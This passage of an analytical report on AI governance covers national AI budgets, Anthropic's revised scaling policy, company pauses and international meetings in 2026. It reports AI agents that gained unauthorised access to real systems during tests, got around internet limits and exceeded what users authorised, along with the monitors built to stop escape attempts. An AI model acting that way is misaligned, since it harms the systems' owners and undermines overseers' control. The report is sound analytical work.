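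Other answers suggest that governance, or the lack of it, sometimes holds deployment back. *Why invest in AI ethics and governance?* (Berente, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a report for IBM, cites surveys in which 56% of executives were delaying major investments in generative AI until they had clarity on standards and regulations, and 72% said their organisations would forgo some benefits because of ethical concerns. The report also describes how the investment firm Fidelity built reviews into each stage of its AI projects. Such reviews can delay projects or limit what a company does with AI, according to the report, so staff sometimes resist them.

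A better test would follow the same companies over time. McKinsey has a start on this, since 552 people answered its state-of-AI survey in both 2025 and 2026. If companies that added controls in 2025 went on to deploy more agents than similar companies that didn't, the case that controls and deployment support each other would be stronger. New laws could be an even better test, because they would force some companies to add controls whether or not they were already doing well.

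The surveys are good evidence against displacement in adopting companies. More of these companies have policies and someone in charge than a year earlier, and the share of AI spending that goes to governance appears to have risen. It is much less clear whether governance has kept up with the number of agents, because the share of the largest companies that are scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a single year while the average maturity score barely changed.

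### India's 0.2%

Governments are easier to compare because they publish what they intend to spend, and critics cite India most readily. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (103.72 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The government divided most of it among seven budget lines.

| Line | Crore rupees (rounded) | Share of the total |
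|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44% |
| Indian-built AI models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Financing for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills and training | 883 | 9% |
| Applications for public problems | 689 | 7% |
| Data sets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The critics' figure of 0.2% is therefore right, but it is a poor measure of how much India cares about safety because nearly half the money is for compute. Chips are expensive, and buying twice as many doesn't double the number of people needed to write a test for bias in a welfare system.

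Leaving out compute raises safety's share in India only to about 0.35%. It is fairer to compare safety with the other budget lines that pay mainly for people. India set aside about 43 times as much for skills and training as for safe and trusted AI, which covers safety research and tools, and about 34 times as much for applications. The applications figure is especially relevant because those are the systems that will need testing.

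India also spends on governance outside the mission's budget. The Reserve Bank pays the officials who supervise how banks use AI, and universities in the government's AI safety institute, announced in January 2025, contribute staff and equipment. AI budgets elsewhere also leave out some governance spending. For example, no AI budget includes the salaries of the US officials who review AI medical devices, though these officials decide which tools hospitals may buy.

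### Britain, the United States and the European Union

In 2023 the British government set up what became the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, with £100 million. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. In its June 2025 spending review, the government promised £2 billion for its AI action plan, including about £1 billion to increase public compute twentyfold by 2030. At £66 million a year, the institute would cost £264 million over four years, about a quarter of the compute money.

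That ratio makes Britain's spending on safety look larger relative to deployment than it is, because the public compute budget is small compared with the AI infrastructure companies are building there. But it also counts some safety spending as deployment, since the institute's researchers can use the public supercomputers for safety tests.

British spending on adoption gives a closer comparison. BridgeAI, one of several programmes, had £100 million to help sectors such as farming, construction and transport take up AI. Hospitals and government departments also buy AI from their own budgets. Still, every year the institute receives the equivalent of about two thirds of BridgeAI's total budget, which makes it hard to argue that Britain underfunded testing in order to promote adoption.

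In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the safety institute that later became CAISI. The Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July to bring their AI into military and administrative work. Each agreement is worth up to $200 million, so the four could total $800 million, 80 times the institute's maximum. The department may not spend the full amounts, and part of any contract goes on testing the systems it buys. But both figures are public money for work on the same companies' models, so this comparison is more meaningful than one between the institute's funding and the whole industry's spending.

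Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 29,000 times the $10 million figure. This ratio compares a government's testing budget with private investment in AI for all purposes. It also understates the share spent on safety, because the $285.9 billion includes money invested in AI developers, which spend an unpublished part of it on safety, while the $10 million includes no private spending.

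International comparisons that leave out private money mislead in the opposite direction, because they make a country with rich companies seem to favour safety more than one whose government has to provide compute itself. The American government builds relatively little compute because companies do it, while India's government buys chips to give start-ups and universities access to them. Stanford HAI warns of a related problem with China, where private investment was $12.4 billion in 2025 but state-backed funds put in a good deal more.

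The European Union's spending is the hardest to classify. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, who would cost about €19 million a year if each cost €150,000. The Commission's plan for AI gigafactories was for €20 billion, about a thousand times that annual cost, but much of the money was to come from companies and member states. In October 2025 the Commission also announced about €1 billion for the adoption of AI in industry and public services, most of it from existing programmes. Some of the AI Office's staff also work on promoting innovation and adoption rather than enforcing rules, so not all of their cost is spending on governance.

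### Comparing the budget with the job

Safety's share of a national AI budget depends too much on who pays for the chips to show how much a government values safety. It is more informative to compare a testing body's budget with those of other programmes that also mainly pay for people, such as skills or help with adoption, or with the work the body has to do.

India does badly on both. About 20 crore rupees over five years is roughly 4 crore a year, enough to employ about eight experienced evaluators if each costs 50 lakh rupees (5 million) a year, including equipment and support. They would serve a country of more than 1.4 billion people whose government describes its approach as "deployment-first". At 2024 exchange rates, Britain's institute has roughly 170 times as much money a year, so it could employ more than 30 times as many evaluators even if each cost five times as much.

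India could reasonably answer that it doesn't need to repeat British tests of whether a frontier model helps someone make a weapon, since a model's knowledge of pathogens is the same in every country. That argument doesn't extend to the deployments India wants most. Someone in India has to check whether a health assistant gives sound advice about tuberculosis in Marathi, or whether a state's welfare software cuts off eligible families, because no foreign institute will.

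## February to December 2026: companies loosen a safety pledge, then pause work after incidents

A company's decision to hold back its own product is the best evidence of its priorities, and companies made several such decisions in 2026. In February Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A few months later Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computer systems.

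### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest frontier safety framework, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. The policy used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. At level 2, where Anthropic placed its models at the time, a model might give information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. At level 3, a model would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

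Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't put them in place in time. The promise covered training more capable models ("scaling") as well as releasing them, because Anthropic reasoned that someone might steal a dangerous model, or that the model might escape while the company's own staff were using it. Anthropic also said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

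From its first version in 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that the second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Even so, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By then 16 companies had made a similar promise in Seoul.

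### What replaced it

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing level 3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from hostile states' hackers is now mainly an industry recommendation, and Anthropic wrote that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations.

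Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, depending on whether a company has a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
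| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation Anthropic seems to consider most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case.

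In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering models that only its staff use if they pose significant extra risks. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of its rivals, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, equal to the number of versions it had issued in the two and a half years before February.

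### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with leading its staff to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also expected that it would be obvious when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act.

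The tests turned out to be much less clear than that. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to convince others to follow.

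Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought they had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards were more than any single company could provide. RAND, an American research institute, judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's central argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

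Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a personal essay the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that added an argument about honesty. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because crossing it could have forced the company to pause for years. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted them to be able to report a danger without shutting down the company.

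He also thinks that people work harder towards goals they can reach, as a runner may do better by trying to beat a personal record than a world record. His best example is the work on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to them without something like the old policy. That policy made those protections a condition of launching new models, so a critic could argue that the example supports keeping such conditions. Karnofsky answers that the pressure came mostly from having announced the goal in public, which would have made missing it embarrassing. If he is right, the new goals should work about as well as the old conditions. A few years of published progress reports should help show whether they do.

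### A pause as a game between two companies

Economists and philosophers use the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, to explain why people may fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. The numbers are hypothetical and measure how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profits and the risk of disaster. A's number comes first.

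| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused.

Anthropic describes roughly this situation, which explains why promises can fail even if everyone is sincere. A law that took 2 points from any company that continued would change the result. Continuing while the other pauses would be worth 2 instead of 4, and continuing together would be worth −1 instead of 1, so each company would do better by pausing, whatever the other did.

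Karnofsky rejects this model, even though he led the policy's rewrite. He wrote that today's environment "does not fit" the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. One way to represent his view is to change B's numbers. Suppose B is behind and would rather keep racing (worth 3) than join a pause that would lock in its disadvantage (worth 2). B then has no reason to make a voluntary deal, however well the companies can check on each other, though a law could still make it pause.

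The game also assumes that pausing alone achieves nothing. Williams and Freund doubt this because they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite while the evidence remains ambiguous, because people would think the company was crying wolf. They disagree about how governments and rivals would react to a warning, which nobody had tested in February 2026.

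### The critics' answer

Many critics agreed that Anthropic should have dropped the old pledge, but objected that people had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty in changing the policy before having to break it, but he thinks Anthropic broke promises and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

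His evidence is what Anthropic employees had said. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the pledge in support. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's essay that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them "to a mast", as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Habryka said Karnofsky was an exception and had always described the commitment to him as weaker.

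Karnofsky concedes part of this, writing that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic also benefited from it, because people worried about AI could more easily justify working at the company or supporting it.

Williams and Freund were negative at first and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and fall behind if it had to pause, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because a company that relies on an exception has a reason to understate how much risk it adds. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards without disclosing more. They would have liked Anthropic to promise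 a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, which would also have given outsiders a first figure for what it spends on safety.

The rewriting fits the crowding-out charge in one important way, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for no longer promising to put safety ahead of its next model. It doesn't show that the company did less safety work, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz compared the loss of the promise to earlier assurances that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities.

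### Breaches during tests

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests.

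None of these incidents involved a customer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. In the three July cases, an outside tester's misconfigured environment let the models reach the internet, whereas the British institute had given its model internet access on purpose.

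Safety testing therefore created danger as well as guarding against it. Anthropic had anticipated this in 2023, when it listed a model escaping during internal use among its reasons to control training. But the old pledge probably would not have required a pause in July 2026. It applied only if a model crossed a capability threshold for which Anthropic lacked safeguards, and Anthropic had never made hacking a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note that the February version removed all references to cyber operations.

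### What the companies held back

The largest known transfer of staff began before the incidents. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Fortune (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move as temporary and part of an earlier company-wide effort. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as news in September, which could make it look like a response to the breaches.

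Anthropic's product teams also stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally train new models worked on safeguards and security, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria. Anthropic moved people from product work to safeguards and security, the reverse of what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024. But Anthropic hasn't published its total number of product engineers, and security protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

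OpenAI's pauses followed the July attack and mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for succeeding. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August, after the run met new safety and security requirements.

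On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* summarises. The company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still on hold when it published the disclosure.

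The widest pause came in September, after an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can operate other software. OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

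| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers and work on new features | Temporarily |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | Less than four weeks |
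| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training, longer for part of it |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

The dates and durations come from the companies, or from journalists quoting them, and what each company stopped isn't always clear. Forkast, a trade publication, attributed OpenAI's training pause to an internal finding about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that the company had slowed down for several reasons, including rapid progress in its research. Nearly all of the 2026 pauses followed accidents, rather than a model reaching a threshold at which the company had promised to pause, although Astra's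 slower release did depend on its capabilities.

A short pause also sacrifices much less than the pause in the game. A company 16 weeks ahead of its nearest rival loses an eighth of its lead by pausing for two weeks. Continuing after a public accident has its own risks, such as lawsuits, angry customers and more break-ins. Stopping for a few weeks was probably in the companies' own interest, whatever their rivals did. That doesn't mean they would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

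Some of the changes may last longer than the pauses. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also now requires outside testers to cut off internet access by default. Controls like these slow a company down only a little, so it has less reason to abandon them when competition increases.

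### Launches and revenue in the same months

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow down. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run yet. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after Astra's release.

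Anthropic's revenue kept growing, reaching about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly seven times its 2025 total. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, compared with more than $40 billion in reports from mid-August. OpenAI didn't confirm the newer figure, and such a large jump in six weeks is reason for some caution.

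These figures don't rule out lost sales from the pauses, because the companies mostly held back future models while continuing to sell existing ones, so any losses would come later. Defenders can say that safety work and rapid deployment went on side by side. Critics can reply that a company earning billions of dollars a month can afford to stop some training for two weeks, and that Astra still came out within a month.

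Critics have a harder time dismissing OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company gave up a planned launch while rivals were releasing new models. Its motive may still have been partly commercial. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a third set of incidents in three months would have hurt sales of OpenAI's other products. Because the fault made the model both dangerous and unattractive to customers, we can't tell from the decision which reason mattered more.

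The delayed training run in Anthropic's prospectus is a similar case. Disclosing it may have made the company look responsible, but it also told investors about a risk to future revenue.

### Should the whole industry slow down?

On 28 July, while OpenAI was still dealing with the attack, Altman said on a podcast that the company might need to pace AI development. A month later Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Each adjective refers to an obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law, they can't easily check whether the others are keeping the agreement, and an agreement that leaves out a major developer may achieve little.

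In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it thought that others would not follow. By September it was asking them to slow down together. These positions are consistent, because in the game a company has reason to refuse to pause alone but to want a joint pause. But the call for a joint slowdown departs from Karnofsky's view that the race isn't a coordination problem. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, described Anthropic as already pacing itself internally while calling on everyone else to do the same.

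Dario Amodei set out a plan on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from supporters of a slower pace, also made the case for one.

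Evaluators inside the companies could matter more than they seem to, because AI companies face the choice in the game again with each new generation of models. If A and B play three times and both pause each time, each gets 9 points. If A secretly continues in the first round and B notices, B will stop pausing, and A gets 4, 1 and 1, a total of 6, which is less than it would have got by pausing. If B takes two rounds to notice, A gets 4, 4 and 1, which is also 9, and if B never notices, A gets 12. An agreement to pause therefore depends on each company's ability to detect cheating quickly. Outside evaluators would also partly answer Williams and Freund's criticism in the spring that Anthropic was "grading its own homework".

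Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported on 15 September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can delay a model when they find a problem, without waiting for rivals to agree.

Others go further and think a slowdown would be a mistake. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as davidad, who wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been "a nice idea in 2024", when they might have led to an international agreement. Davidad no longer finds that plausible and thinks racing is now the best way to make things go well for most people alive today. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed his view of voluntary slowdowns, but did not explicitly endorse his view of racing.

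Zuckerberg's argument works best for dangers that a company can see and would have to pay for, such as an agent that breaks into someone else's servers, because the company soon hears from the victim. It works much less well for uncertain dangers that would fall mostly on other people, such as a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic's tests could not show whether that risk was high or low, and a company that paused anyway would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit. Companies have the least reason to pause alone for this kind of danger, yet it is the main reason they gave for writing safety frameworks.

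## July to December 2026: international meetings return to safety

In the second half of 2026, governments tried six times to cooperate on AI, with each other or with companies. Most of these efforts dealt with safety, which had taken up only one short paragraph of the Paris statement and about 100 words of the New Delhi declaration.

| Date | Meeting or text | Who took part or signed | Who stayed out | Legal force |
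|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | All 193 UN member states | Nobody, though the US sent only working-level officials | None; a discussion |
| 21 September | Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain and France | None |
| 25 September | US-China dialogue on AI | The two governments | All other countries | None; an agreement to talk |
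| 29 September | White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | None; voluntary |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Security | At first six countries, plus companies and civil society groups | US, Britain and Japan joined the meeting but weren't among the first to sign | None |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the hosts, Barbados and the UN | No negotiated text for countries to sign | None |

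### The Global Dialogue met before the attack

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue so that every country could discuss the governance of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That figure is hard to take literally, because it leaves only 82 countries with any experience, and 90 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. Still, the meeting was far more representative than Bletchley.

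Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, alongside the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. It had been the subject of one of five working groups in Paris and one of seven in New Delhi. The inclusion of safety in Geneva can't have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began four days after the session ended.

The organisers had consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the training, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. This weakens the idea that hosts such as India pushed safety aside against their guests' wishes. Most governments represent countries that build no frontier AI, and many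 of them seem to have wanted the change.

The American delegate, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Ten days earlier in Washington, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom at the Geneva session.

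The UN's new 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also presented its first report. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It made no policy recommendations because it thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

At a Brookings meeting later that month, some participants thought the Geneva discussion had been too abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

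### Norway and Finland ask for an inspector

By September the incidents were public. On the 21st, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked for action from three groups:

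- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

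Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but governments have never agreed on what to measure in an AI model. The proposed institution would still need the thresholds that ministers have left undefined since the Seoul summit.

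Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. The word "mandatory" is especially weak because the leaders directed it at companies, which can make a test compulsory for their own staff but not for a competitor. Only governments can make tests compulsory for all companies, and the signatories didn't promise to do so.

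The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among them. Britain, South Korea, France and India, which had each hosted a summit in the series, did not sign at the launch either. By 20 November, 32 countries and the European Commission supported the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

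Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misidentified the problem. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that people were losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European AI law and the laws against hacking. He expected the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions to end the companies' recklessness quickly.

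Spielkamp is right that governments don't need a new institution to investigate a break-in. But prosecutors usually act after someone has suffered harm, and the threshold proposal is meant for models that could do great damage but haven't yet. Enforcement by Brussels and Washington would also leave other countries depending on two authorities they don't control.

### What Washington agreed to

Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. Xi said that AI should remain "always under human control". The next day the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange planned for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

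The two governments promised only to talk, but that could still be useful in an emergency. If a company in one country was testing an AI agent and it broke into a power grid in the other, the two governments would need a quick way to establish that it was an accident and not an attack. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

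On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could make up for weak internal oversight in many companies' safety frameworks, but the companies can withdraw without penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation.

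The signatories disagreed about the most important question, which was how fast to develop AI. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for slower development that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta supported continued rapid development, so an accord that all five could sign was unlikely to slow any of them down.

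Trump told reporters in Ireland in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the previous Saturday he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

His administration had chosen voluntary arrangements before the incidents. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't say what officials should use the access for, beyond deciding whether the model is covered. The incidents led Washington to hold more talks and ask companies for more promises, but it still opposed the compulsory testing that Norway and Finland wanted.

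### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron held a meeting of about 50 people, in Paris and by video. The leaders of Britain, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral also took part. The meeting followed up on talks at the G7 summit in Évian in June, where Macron had invited AI executives to lunch with the leaders.

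The participants produced the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises in detail.

| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers together | A common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
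| | Non-sensitive test results in a standard format, in one public repository |
| | Better early warnings and reporting of serious incidents |
| Developers | Publishing the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their models |
| | Evaluation by qualified independent experts |
| | Mechanisms for shutting a model down, and stronger internal oversight |
| Governments | Clearer liability for large-scale harm, including across borders |
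| | Secure channels for whistleblowers |

These promises again cover the dangers that ministers named in Seoul and that the signatories in Paris and New Delhi left out. The public repository could be the most useful part, because a shared format would at least make missing results easier to notice.

The Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because those included a promise to stop. The Paris duties, as ABC Color lists them, require developers to be able to shut a model down but let them decide when. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the Élysée specified no timetable or sanctions.

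Six countries signed at first: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The list of participants included no EU officials, according to *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. That would give the promises force, which they now lack, because few developers could afford to lose customers across Europe. But France shares a single market with the rest of the EU, so it would need the support of the EU institutions that weren't on the list.

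Some leaders linked safety to the benefits of AI or wanted to keep their own methods of monitoring models. Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned treatments for cancer and dementia, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might monitor models differently.

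### Two roundtables in Bridgetown

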